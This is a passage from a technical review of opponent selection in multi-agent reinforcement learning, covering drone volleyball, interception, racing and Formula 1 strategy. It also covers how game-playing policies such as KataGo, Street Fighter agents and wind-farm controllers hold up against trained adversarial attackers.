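| Pure self-play | 98.6% | 55% | 1072 | 75.8% | 59% | 1077 |
| Checkpoint self-play | 80.4% | 63% | 927 | 88.9% | 52% | 906 |
| PSRO, even mixture | 68.5% | 35% | 854 | 99.5% | 28% | 750 |
| PSRO, equilibrium mixture | 60.7% | 47% | 1147 | 85.8% | 61% | 1268 |

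The one-a-side exploitability results are as game theory predicts. The exploiter beat the pure self-play policy almost every time and did worst against PSRO's equilibrium mixture. Matches between the four methods would not have revealed this weakness in pure self-play, which won 55% of its matches against the others.

Checkpoint self-play and PSRO with an even mixture train against nearly the same opponents. They differ mainly in that checkpoint self-play starts each new policy from the previous one. It won far more matches in both versions of the game, probably because its policies did not have to relearn how to fly and hit a ball. The restarted exploiters in TStarBot-X had similar trouble catching up. In a physical task, where basic control takes a long time to learn, the starting point of each policy may matter as much as its opponents.

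The exploitability ranking changed in three-a-side volleyball, where pure self-play was the least exploitable method. This is weak evidence for self-play. All four methods learned to serve but did not learn more advanced teamwork. An exploiter has to learn the same difficult game, so a low win rate may only mean that the exploiter also played poorly. The published table also omits the spread between training runs. In six-a-side volleyball, none of the methods learned to serve the ball into the opponents' court.

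The Elo ratings are also misleading here. Xu and colleagues found that pure self-play is the equilibrium choice among the four methods, so none of the others beats it more than half the time. Yet PSRO with the equilibrium mixture is rated 191 points above pure self-play in the three-a-side game, a gap that predicts it wins 75% of their matches. The ratings also reflect how reliably each method beats the weaker members of a fixed population.

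In the three-a-side game, changing the policy's structure helped more than changing its opponents. Xu and colleagues used PPO to train separate skills, such as serving, passing and attacking, and coordinated the drones with simple hand-written rules for when each should use them. This team won 69.5% of 1,000 matches against the pure self-play policy.

### Learning skills before strategy

In *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), the strategy is learned as well. Training has three stages:

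1. PPO trains seven basic skills separately, each with its own reward. Skills that follow each other in play also follow each other in training, so a drone learns to attack a ball that a teammate has just set up.
2. The skills are frozen, and a single strategy network learns to assign them to the three drones. It makes a decision only when a racket hits the ball or the ball crosses the net. Its opponents come from a population of up to five earlier strategies, mixed according to their equilibrium.
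3. The skills and the strategy improve together against the frozen team from stage two. A refined skill joins the collection if it helps the team win more than 70% of its matches. A new strategy network then learns to use the larger collection.

The final team won an average of 82.9% of its matches against five baselines, which were the rule-based team and four teams trained with the same regimes as in *VolleyBots*. It won 71% of its matches against the strongest baseline, the rule-based team, which implies an average of about 86% against the other four. The large margin does not show that Zhang and colleagues found a better set of training opponents, because the four learned baselines also lacked separate skills and a strategy network, and one of them used the same equilibrium mixture as stage two.

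Comparing the stages is more informative because both teams have the same basic structure. The stage-three team beat the stage-two team in 71.5% of matches, with a standard deviation of 8 points. However, the stage-three team had trained against the stage-two team, so it was playing a familiar opponent.

Zhang and colleagues also built a harder test from ten policies that came from separate training runs. They calculated the equilibrium mixture of the ten, which gave weight to only three, and used it as an opponent. The stage-two team won 31.4% of its matches against this mixture, and the final, stage-three team won 47.6%, which is close to even. Six of the ten policies came from stages two and three of the same method, so the test is weaker evidence of how the team would perform against opponents trained in other ways.

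The third stage also produced a new tactic that nobody had written a reward for. Earlier teams always used three touches, in which one drone passed the ball, the second set it up and the third attacked. After stage three, the second drone sometimes sent the ball straight over the net, catching the opponents unprepared.

Other experiments show how sensitive such training is to choices that have nothing to do with opponents:

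- **Updating the skills one at a time.** When Zhang and colleagues trained all the skills at once, the team won almost no matches against the stage-two team. Training one skill at a time produced teams that won more than half. Even skills on the same team make the environment non-stationary for each other.
- **Staying close to the old skill.** A moderate penalty for moving away from the original skill worked well. Without the penalty, the team rarely won, and with a penalty 100 times stronger, performance collapsed.
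- **Collecting the right data.** The strategy network makes few decisions, so most time steps contain no useful example for it. Training only on the moments when it made a decision gave a population that won 90.5% of its matches against one trained on ordinary batches.

In the last experiment, both populations chose opponents by the same rule. Researchers who compared two training regimes but handled the data differently in each could easily mistake an effect of the data handling for a benefit of the opponents.

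### Interceptor drones

The clearest advantage from training against past opponents appears in a simulated chase. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) trained three pursuer drones to catch an evader in nets fixed below their bodies. The evader must survive for ten seconds. All the drones can manoeuvre equally well, but the evader must stay in a smaller space at the centre of the arena.

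The two sides have different jobs, so one policy can't play against a copy of itself. The pursuers train against frozen evaders, and then the evader trains against frozen pursuers. Each side saves a snapshot when it performs well enough against the other side's whole pool. Half of the training episodes use the opponent's latest policy, and the rest use prioritized sampling.

A plain win rate would be a poor guide to difficulty here, because an evader that crashes by itself teaches the pursuers nothing. Gavin and Bronz therefore score each episode for the pursuers as

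$$\rho = \begin{cases} 1 - t/\tau & \text{if they catch the evader at time } t,\\ 0 & \text{if they crash or the evader survives},\\ 1 & \text{if the evader crashes},\end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is the length of the episode. The sampling weight is $(1-\rho)^2$. An evader that the pursuers usually catch after two seconds has a score of 0.8 and a weight of 0.04. One that always survives has a weight of 1, so it appears 25 times as often. One that always crashes has a weight of zero. This rule keeps incompetent early checkpoints out of training without discarding every old policy.

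Gavin and Bronz compared this regime with two simpler ones. In the first, each side trained only against the other's latest policy, and in the second, against a scripted opponent. They tested every team of pursuers against every evader in 10,000 episodes. Each cell below gives the share of episodes in which the pursuers caught the evader, followed by the share in which only the pursuers crashed.

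| Pursuers' training opponents | Scripted evader | Evader trained against latest pursuers | Evader trained with prioritized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted evader | 65.2% / 11.9% | 23.0% / 64.4% | 3.5% / 84.3% |
| Latest evader only | 69.3% / 9.0% | 50.9% / 22.5% | 22.5% / 32.1% |
| Latest and prioritized past evaders | 88.1% / 4.1% | 93.3% / 4.0% | 88.4% / 7.7% |

The pursuers trained with past opponents were the best against all three evaders, including the scripted one that another group of pursuers had practised against exclusively. They caught the evader from the latest-only run 93% of the time, while the pursuers trained alongside that evader caught it only 51% of the time. Familiarity can't explain this result, so it is better evidence of robustness than the mixed races of Geles and colleagues, where the league's pool resembled the test field.

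The pursuers' safety depended heavily on the opponent. Those trained against the scripted evader crashed in 12% of episodes when they chased it and in 84% when they chased the most agile evader. Tests against the scripted evader alone would have made them seem fairly safe.

The experiment does not show that the prioritized weighting was necessary. A third group of pursuers, trained half against the latest evaders and half against past evaders drawn uniformly, might have done just as well. The results also appear to come from one training run per method, so the variation between runs is unknown, as in the four-drone study.

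As in volleyball, another design choice had an effect similar to that of the choice of training opponents. In the main version, each policy controls the drone's total thrust and rotation rates. When the policies instead set a velocity for a conventional controller to follow, pursuers trained with the same prioritized sampling caught the most agile evader only 17.7% of the time, because they could not turn sharply enough.

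### Racing against frozen copies

Two other drone-racing systems train against frozen versions of the learner. In the first, *SPIRAL* (Akgün, 2025), a drone learns to fly the track alone, then races its best past policy, and finally joins a four-drone race. Akgün compared SPIRAL in simulation with a game-theoretic planner and with PPO trained without self-play. The planner repeatedly predicts what the other drones will do during the race and calculates a best response.

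| Method | Two drones: lap time and success | Four drones: lap time and success |
|---|---|---|
| Racing past policies | 13.7 s, 69% | 13.7 s, 56% |
| Game-theoretic planner | 14.3 s, 81% | 14.4 s, 62% |
| PPO without self-play | 16.3 s, 80% | 17.8 s, 31% |

Success means completing the course without a collision. Self-play produced the fastest drone in both tests, but never the most reliable. In the two-drone race, its success rate was 11 percentage points lower than that of PPO without self-play, although 50 races are too few to be confident that this difference is real. In the four-drone race, its success rate was 25 points higher than that of PPO without self-play, which is harder to attribute to chance. Self-play therefore seems to have helped the drone race among several others, while the reward for quick laps still encouraged it to take risks.

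The second system, described in *Curriculum-Based Iterative Self-Play for Scalable Multi-Drone Racing* (Akgün, 2025), replaces all the frozen opponents with the latest policy whenever the learner wins often enough. Before it meets any opponents, the learner trains alone in five stages, with rising speeds and stricter collision rules. Four drones trained this way had a success rate of 93.5% on a ring-shaped track and 97% on a figure-eight. Without the first four stages, the success rate fell to zero on the ring and 30% on the figure-eight.

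The comparison tests the order in which the drone learns its skills. It doesn't include a version that keeps the solo training and removes self-play, so how much the frozen opponents contribute remains unknown. Akgün lists a league of diverse past policies as future work.

### Formula 1 strategy

In *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2026), the agent acts as the race strategist. On each lap it decides how much fuel and battery energy to use, whether to make a pit stop and which tyres to fit. It starts from a frozen policy trained to minimize race time alone. A second network learns to correct this policy's decisions in response to a rival.

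The first opponent is the original single-car policy. A new policy enters the pool when its Elo rating exceeds the current best by 10 points, with at least 50 episodes between additions. Each training race draws an opponent at random from the highest-ranked policies. Fieni and colleagues ran 12,000 training races in about three hours on a workstation, and performance levelled off within the first 2,000.

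A 10-point lead predicts a win rate of only 51.4%, so this entry requirement is lenient. Choosing only the top-ranked policies as opponents is stricter. It avoids wasting races on weak rivals, but it could remove useful ones. A specialist that beats the best policy but loses to everyone else would have a low rating and might never appear in training. A league with exploiters is designed to keep such opponents.

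After training, the best of four policies had an Elo rating of 1970, while the others had between 914 and 970. The best policy beat every rival in the reported duels. Its lead of about 1,000 points is not a reliable measure of its winning margin, because an unbeaten player's rating keeps rising as long as it plays.

In one simulated race of about 90 minutes, the best policy won by 12.8 seconds. It stayed far enough behind its rival to avoid turbulent air, saved fuel and made its first pit stop three laps earlier. The fresh tyres then let it get ahead when the rival stopped, a manoeuvre known in racing as an undercut.

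All four policies also finished sooner than the original single-car policy when they started behind a rival. This shows that it helps to observe an opponent and practise against one. Fieni and colleagues did not compare their pool with pure self-play or a larger set of past policies.

Rewarding the agents only for winning made training unstable and encouraged them to concentrate on interfering with each other, so the final reward also depends on the time gap to the rival at every lap. As in the drone races, the reward influences whether an agent wins by going faster or by slowing its rival down, a lesson that also applies to contact sports.

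### Soccer robots and racing cars

Several well-known systems used similar training outside drone sports. In 2024, Haarnoja and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small bipedal robots in simulation to play one-against-one soccer against earlier versions of their own policy. The policy then worked on physical robots without further training. The main numerical results compare its movement with that of a scripted controller; for example, it walked 181% faster. These results show that the robots learned to move well, but provide little evidence about which opponents they needed in training.

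Werner and colleagues (2023) trained team-racing policies through self-play in simulation, then raced them on one-tenth-scale cars. In the video game *Gran Turismo*, Wurman and colleagues (2022) trained a driving policy against a mix of the game's built-in drivers and other learned policies, and it beat leading human players. A 2025 successor drives from camera images and on-board sensor data and beat the game's built-in drivers. Like the Formula 1 system, these projects support training against varied or past opponents, but they did not measure how much those opponents contributed.

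### What changes on hardware

A single robot can fail on hardware because its motors, sensors or surroundings differ from the simulation. In a contest, the opponent's behaviour changes for the same reasons. Suppose two drones each stray from their simulated path by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the distance between them along that direction is

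$$\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14\ \text{cm}.$$

An error that affects both drones equally would cancel out. For example, two drones that both fly 10 cm too low are still the same distance apart. But a weak battery or a delayed signal on one drone changes the gap, and then both policies react to a situation that may not have occurred in training. Each reaction can make the situation less familiar to the other drone. In the two-drone races of Pasumarti and colleagues, for example, a badly transferred policy contributed to its rivals' crashes.

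A pool of past policies does not necessarily cover such behaviour. A checkpoint saved in simulation still flies with simulated motors, so its mistakes differ from those of a fully trained policy on a faulty drone. Varying the opponents' physical properties as well as their policies during training would address this more directly.

The volleyball experiments are still far from a physical match. Xu and colleagues flew a real drone that repeatedly bounced a ball on its racket, using a motion-capture system to track both. To prepare the policy, they varied the ball's bounce in simulation and rewarded smooth movements. The real drone received commands for total thrust and rotation rates. The simulated matches used separate control of each rotor, which had worked slightly better in simulation but requires a more accurate model of the hardware. Playing a real match might therefore mean giving up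 some of the agility that the simulated results depend on. Zhang and colleagues report preliminary physical experiments but think their full policies would probably not transfer without further work.

Contact also has much milder consequences in simulation. In the interception study, the pursuers gain 10 points for a catch and lose 0.1 for touching the evader's body, and the episode continues after the contact. This helps them learn to approach closely despite early mistakes. On real drones, the same contact could break a propeller. The reported crash rates may not reveal this problem, because such contact does not end an episode. Pursuers meant for real use would need a penalty that reflects the damage, even if it makes the task harder to learn.

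Training directly on hardware is rarely practical. Each of the basic volleyball skills took a billion steps to learn, which is about 230 days of continuous flight at 50 decisions per second. Akgün notes that physical tests are also expensive, can endanger people and are hard to repeat under identical conditions. Researchers therefore train in simulation and use their few physical trials for testing.

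The number of trials needed depends on the size of the difference. Distinguishing success rates of 69% and 80%, as in the two-drone *SPIRAL* test, would take about 245 races per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The difference in the interception result is much larger. If its catch rates of 22.5% and 88.4% carried over to real drones, about ten attempts per method would probably be enough. At the simulated rates, only the pursuers would crash in about four of those 20 attempts. This would be an affordable first test of whether training against past opponents also helps on hardware.

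| System | Training opponents | Comparison made | Hardware | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-a-side drone volleyball | Current copy, past policies or a PSRO population | Four regimes | Solo ball-bouncing only | Equilibrium PSRO was hardest to exploit |
| Three-a-side drone volleyball, *VolleyBots* | The same four regimes | Four regimes and a rule-based team | No matches | The rule-based team won 69.5% against pure self-play |
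| Three-a-side volleyball with learned skills | Equilibrium mixture, then a frozen stage-two team | Training stages and five baselines | Preliminary tests | Stage three won 71.5% against stage two |
| Interceptor drones | Latest opponent and prioritized past opponents | Latest opponent only, and scripted opponent | None | 88.4% caught, compared with 22.5% and 3.5%, against the most agile evader |
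| Drone racing, *SPIRAL* | Best past policies | No self-play, and a planner | None | Fastest laps, but less reliable than the planner |
| Drone racing with solo stages first | Frozen copies, replaced after enough wins | With and without the early solo stages | None | At least 93.5% success with four drones |
| Formula 1 strategy | Top-ranked past policies | Original single-car policy | None | Better race times when starting behind |
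| Bipedal soccer | Earlier versions of the policy | Movement compared with a scripted controller | One-against-one play | Skills transferred without further training |
| Small-scale team car racing | Self-play | No comparison of regimes considered here | One-tenth-scale cars | Policies transferred to physical races |
| *Gran Turismo*, 2022 | Built-in drivers and learned policies | Human players | None, video game | Beat leading human players |
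| *Gran Turismo*, 2025 | No comparison of opponent regimes considered here | Built-in drivers | None, video game | Beat them using camera images and on-board data |

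## How well trained policies withstand dedicated attackers

Most of the robots and vehicles described so far faced opponents that were not trained specifically to beat them. The exploiters in the volleyball study were an exception. Researchers have also tested policies against dedicated attackers in fighting games, simulated sports, Go and a wind farm, and some of these tests compare training regimes.

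### Attacking a frozen policy

In each of these tests, researchers freeze the finished policy, usually called the victim, and train an exploiter against it. A win proves that the victim has a weakness, but the exploiter's win rate is only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. An exploiter may lose only because it trained badly, so careful researchers repeat the attack several times.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers accept this limitation because computing an exact best response requires working through the whole game tree, which is impossible in large games. In small games, the paper's learned estimate converged to the exact value. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computation because it searches directly for situations in which a policy blunders instead of training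 an attacker.

An attacker might also win simply because it is the better player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore look for a cycle in which the attacker beats the victim, the victim beats an ordinary opponent, and the ordinary opponent beats the attacker. They also report how much compute they used to train the attacker, since anyone could beat a program by training a stronger one for longer.

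*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) argues that attacking a frozen victim is a realistic test, because engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, as further training could introduce new faults. Freezing the model also gives an attacker a target that never adapts.

### Every regime loses in *Street Fighter*

In *Street Fighter*, exploiters beat the league agents and the agents from every other regime that Li and colleagues tested. The agents saw only the screen image, and both sides played the same character. All regimes used the same PPO settings and started from the same policy, which had learned by fighting the game's hardest scripted opponent. Li and colleagues froze the highest-rated agent from each regime and trained a PPO exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The table gives results for the left and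 right sides of the screen, with the spread over three repetitions.

| Regime | Training steps (millions) | Best Elo | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94 ± 5% / 94 ± 0% |
| Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97 ± 2% / 88 ± 5% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100 ± 0% / 95 ± 1% |
| Independent PPO | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96 ± 3% / 91 ± 3% |
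| Independent PPO, one side learning slowly | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96 ± 2% / 90 ± 5% |
| PPO against the scripted opponent only | – | – | 99 ± 2% / 99 ± 1% |
| Scripted opponent | – | 1395 / 1541 | – |

None of these exploiters' win rates is close to the 50% expected against an equilibrium policy. The ratings are also a poor guide to which agents best resist exploiters. The lowest-rated agent in the table, at 919, lost 90% of its matches to an exploiter, and the right-hand league agent, rated almost 600 points higher, lost 94%. Training against learning opponents may have helped a little, since the policy trained only against the scripted opponent lost 99% of its matches on both sides.

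People could also exploit the agents. The agents defended sensibly when a human player attacked, but they lost fairly consistently to players who crouched defensively and kicked low at the right moments.

The league's higher rating may come partly from its training budget, which was 14 times that of independent PPO. But training length cannot explain all the differences in rating. Independent PPO had stopped improving by the end of its training, and fictitious self-play reached about the same rating as independent PPO after more than five times as many steps. PSRO trained for less time than fictitious self-play but reached a higher rating. Only a comparison with equal training budgets could separate the effect of the league's opponents from that of its larger budget.

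Two choices probably made all these agents easier to exploit. First, Li and colleagues set PPO's entropy bonus to zero, below the range that worked best for Rudolph and colleagues. Both players in a fighting game act at once, so an attacker can easily exploit a player who behaves predictably. Second, the exploiters faced only one policy from each regime. The test is still useful to a team that deploys a single network, but the results don't show that the mixtures of policies behind fictitious play and PSRO were weak.

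A chapter of the 2026 thesis *Reinforcement Learning* by Zihan Ding, a member of the *FightLadder* team, reprints the same experiments, so it is not an independent replication.

### Simulated sports

Gleave and colleagues attacked humanoid policies that Bansal and colleagues had published. These policies had trained against random past versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps, so the experiment tests checkpoint self-play. The attackers trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many.

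In one of the games, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The blocker that had trained alongside the runner won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

These falls happened because the runner could see the blocker. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, but it did worse against the normal blocker, which won 78% of the time. An attacker can therefore exploit information that helps a policy against ordinary opponents.

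Unfamiliar behaviour alone rarely beat the victims in two of the three games. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, and the result was the same in sumo wrestling. In the third game, a penalty shoot-out, such opponents won 30% to 50% of the time, so unfamiliarity explains part of the attack's success there.

The attack did not always work. A humanoid sumo wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the attacker had to avoid falling and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of matches, less than the best ordinary opponent. Attackers did badly in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because an attacker can vary fewer joint positions, 15 compared with 24 for humanoids, but the two bodies also differ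 in how easily they fall.

On this account, a racing drone may be harder to confuse than a humanoid because it receives only six numbers about each rival. It can still lose to an opponent that physically blocks it.

The obvious defence, training the runner against its attacker, cut the adversarial blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the attacker lost its ability to deal with a normal blocker. Training against both kinds of opponent mostly prevented this, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained new attackers against the retrained runners, the new attackers won at least as often as the first attacker originally had. They won by lying in the runner's path and tripping it. Retraining had apparently removed the runner's strange sensitivity to the blocker's posture but left an ordinary physical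 weakness.

Later work is more encouraging. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) claims that retraining a victim against the paper's own, stronger attackers makes it more resilient to attackers produced by other algorithms. The strength of such a claim depends on whether those other attackers trained before or after the victim was retrained. Czempin and Gleave (2022) write in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that a similar study by Guo and colleagues never trained a new attacker against the retrained policy, though it found that practice against strong attackers helped against weaker ones.

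### Go programs

The victims in the sports games played worse than people do, so more skill might have removed their weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, which learned by playing against itself. KataGo searches possible continuations before each move, and its strength depends on the number of "visits" in this search. With a few thousand visits, it is far stronger than any human player.

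The first attacker led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

Repeating the attack against the corrected program revealed a deeper weakness. The new attacker leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

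| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

More search helped, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. A racing drone that makes 50 decisions per second does not have time for such a search.

KataGo beats professionals, human amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so this is a clear case of the cycle that Wang and colleagues were looking for. It also complicates the picture of games as spinning tops, in which cycles shrink as skill rises, because KataGo does not fit neatly into any of the top's layers. A population that contained all sensible styles of Go could still lack the attacker's style, which is not a sensible way to play.

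The weakness extended to other superhuman programs. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the attack. This made the known attacker almost harmless. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the updated program at 4,096 visits.

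*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences more systematically. The first was KataGo's training on attack positions, which had continued for longer by then. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, with the victim playing 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The third was a new program trained with a vision transformer, in case KataGo's usual type of network was causing the weakness.

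| Defence | Against the known attacker | Against later attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | Never lost | Lost 91% at 512 visits to a new trick, and 56% at 65,536 visits to a new ring attack |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few percent of games | Lost 81% at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096 to a newcomer; lost 42% at 65,536 to the last attacker in the series |
| Transformer network | Lost 2.5% at 512 visits | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

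The nine rounds gave the defended program some protection when it searched deeply. After about 1,400 GPU-days of training, an attacker that had not seen the earlier rounds won only 4% of games against it at 4,096 visits. Yet the last attacker, which had built on its predecessors, still won 42% at 65,536 visits. A defender should therefore test with attackers that have been able to adapt to the defence as it developed.

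Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Almost all the effective attacks were variations on the ring, which a human beginner can learn to avoid after one explanation, but the network seemed to learn each variation separately.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the remaining common cause, since a program that plays only against its equal gains little from exploring unusual positions. They call PSRO a promising alternative. Nobody has shown that it would produce a Go program without this weakness, and KataGo's size makes the experiment expensive.

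### What a larger population contributes

Czempin and Gleave carried out that comparison in two much smaller games, a zero-sum version of laser tag and Simple Push. In Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other must infer it. They trained a main policy against $n$ opponents that also kept learning and differed only in their random start. Each of the $n+1$ policies trained for 25 million steps, and the attackers then trained for up to 50 million.

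In laser tag, an attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform a self-play policy, and almost twice as many to outperform a policy trained with 80 opponents. Training the latter policy took 81 times as many steps as self-play, or about 2 billion in total, and attackers that trained for long enough still outperformed it on average. Self-play policies also varied a lot in how well they resisted attack. Some did well, so a team might find a good one with much less training by producing several and testing each against attackers.

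Training against a population helped more in Simple Push. Two opponents were enough to make the policy as successful against a new attacker as the self-play policy was against its own training partner, and larger populations added nothing. The attacker needed at least as many training steps as the victim. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the population size needed depends on the number of distinct strategies in a game, which is small here. Attackers found no weakness in the original Simple Push, so the study used a version in which players could send each other meaningless signals. The defence may have taught the policy only to ignore these signals.

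*Learning to Contest* (2026) tests policies in a game in which six agents share a resource and a free-rider tries to take more than its share. A score of 1 is a fair outcome, and 6 means that the group has no protection. When a best-responding free-rider attacked, policies trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51, while policies trained against one fixed, always greedy opponent scored between 1.90 and 2.24. The experiment shows that training against learned exploiters gave better protection than training against a single scripted one, but it does not compare learned exploiters with past checkpoints or independent learners.

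The one-a-side volleyball result supports the same conclusion, since PSRO's equilibrium mixture was the hardest to exploit there. *Street Fighter* remains the counterexample. Its agents act on images and have many more ways to fight, and the scripted opponent's high rating shows that none had mastered the game. A population can cover the main strategies in a small game, but in a large one all its members may share the same gaps.

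### Corrupted sensors and missing actions

An attacker does not have to be a player in the game. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, trained a controller for two simulated wind turbines, one behind the other. The front turbine slows the wind that reaches the rear one. Turning the front rotor slightly out of the wind costs it some power but pushes this wake aside, which can raise the total. The controller earns

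$$r = \frac{P_{\text{controller}}}{P_{\text{no steering}}} - 1,$$

where $P$ is the power of the whole farm. An adversary earns the negative of this reward. It can falsify the sensor readings within limits, for example by up to 10 degrees for wind direction and 4 m/s for wind speed.

Quick and colleagues compared three ways of training the controller with PPO. Their names for these methods differ from those used elsewhere, and what they call self-play is independent learning by two separate agents.

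| Name in the study | Adversary in training |
|---|---|
| Arms race | Only the latest frozen adversary |
| Synthetic self-play | All earlier adversaries and random sensor noise, drawn with equal probability |
| Self-play | One adversary that learns at the same time |

They then took the best controller and the strongest adversary from each method, added a controller trained only with random noise, and tested the combinations in five wind conditions. The arms-race controller did best, and even its worst result was 7.9% more power than without steering. At worst, the controller trained with random noise lost 39% and another lost 32%.

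This ranking is surprising because training against only the latest opponent usually causes forgetting, as it did here. One arms-race controller lost the ability to handle random noise, and another lost the ability to work with accurate sensors. The controller with the 7.9% result was number 7 in its series, chosen because it had done well in testing. Controllers trained against all earlier adversaries produced the most power with accurate sensors in nearly every round, although forgetting eventually affected them too. The study shows that an arms race can produce a good controller, but not that it reliably does. Quick and colleagues warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results.

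The 7.9% is also only the lowest result against a few selected adversaries, not a true worst case. None of them trained against the finished controller after it was selected. In the arms race, adversaries consistently beat the controllers they had trained against, so a new adversary trained against the finished controller might push the result well below 7.9%.

The study did not measure mechanical loads. It only notes that, under attack, the controller trained with random noise requested extreme rotor angles that would probably break a real machine. The simulation also had no turbulence, and wind speeds stayed between 6 and 7 m/s. Power gains alone would not show that such a controller is safe.

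An older type of controller in the same study, which calculates rotor angles from a physical model, had a protection that none of the learned controllers had. Its designers limited how false readings could influence the angles, so at worst an adversary could make it behave as if there were no steering. Unlike adversarial training, this design guarantees that limit against every adversary, including those nobody has trained, provided the turbines still have the true wind direction.

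*When Actions Disappear* (2026) examines another kind of attack, in which an adversary removes some of a player's legal actions. Self-play agents in poker and other games coped much better with random removals than with targeted ones, and the gap grew with the size of the poker game. In the largest version, with 5,531 states, the targeted attack had 4.8 times the effect of random removal. The agents included NFSP, which learns an average policy, and further training did not help them recover. A failing motor also removes some of a drone's available actions, but the failure isn't timed to do the most harm.

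### Average case and worst case

These experiments and the earlier races measure different quantities. Let $D$ be the distribution of opponents that a policy will meet. Its average-case and worst-case performance are

$$A(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim D}\left[J(\pi, \mu)\right], \qquad W(\pi) = \min_{\mu} J(\pi, \mu).$$

Suppose a drone wins 95% of its races against every style of opponent except one, against which it wins 5%. If that style appears in 1% of races, the drone wins 94.1% on average, but its worst-case win rate is 5%. Removing the weakness would raise the average by less than a percentage point, so ordinary training provides little incentive to remove it, and it would barely show in ordinary test results.

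A varied pool mainly improves $A$, most reliably when $D$ resembles the pool. The four-drone and interception studies both fit this description, although the pursuers in the interception study also coped with evaders from other training runs. Improving $W$ requires opponents that keep searching for weaknesses. AlphaStar's league includes exploiters for this reason, but it only covers the weaknesses they find.

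No one has published a measurement of $W$ for a racing drone. Geles and colleagues did not train exploiters, and Pasumarti and colleagues leave for future work opponents that adapt quickly to new strategies. A claim that league training makes drones robust should therefore specify which opponents they are robust against.

Racing also makes $W$ harder to interpret, because it is not zero-sum. No policy can fully prevent an opponent that disregards its own result from flying into the drone. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls such behaviour self-sabotage, meaning that an agent acts against its own interests in the game. In its example of a cooperative game, an adversary whose only objective is to hurt its partner ruins the outcome whatever the partner does, so the partner can learn nothing from it. A drone trained against such opponents might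 learn to stay far behind the others.

Researchers can instead consider the worst case only among opponents with plausible aims. Kuutti and colleagues did this for driving in 2021, as Czempin and Gleave describe. They trained adversarial cars to cause collisions but counted only those the victim could have prevented. Policies trained by imitation were still vulnerable. When the team retrained them against several adversaries, it also penalized large changes in behaviour, because the best response to hostile drivers may work poorly among normal ones.

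### Opponents who are not optimizers

One objection is that real pilots and drivers do not behave like exploiters. They are trying to win a fight or reach a destination, and they do not practise for millions of steps against one policy. If this objection is right, $A$ is the figure that matters and a low $W$ has little practical importance.

The experiments partly support this. Many people used KataGo for years, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before their attack. In two of the three humanoid games, random or motionless opponents almost never won. An exploiter's 97% win rate does not estimate how often a policy will fail in normal use.

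People learn from repeated encounters. The *Street Fighter* players found without a training algorithm that low kicks worked. Once somebody has found a weakness, others can exploit it too, as happened in Go. A driver who notices that autonomous cars always yield has a reason to push in front of them, and a frozen policy will keep yielding. A racing pilot who meets the same drone all season has the motive and the opportunity to look for patterns in how it flies.

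Large deployments are also more likely to face rare dangerous patterns. Suppose ordinary drivers accidentally produce such a pattern once in 10 million encounters. A single test car may never come across it, but a fleet of 10,000 cars with 1,000 encounters each per day would face it about once a day.

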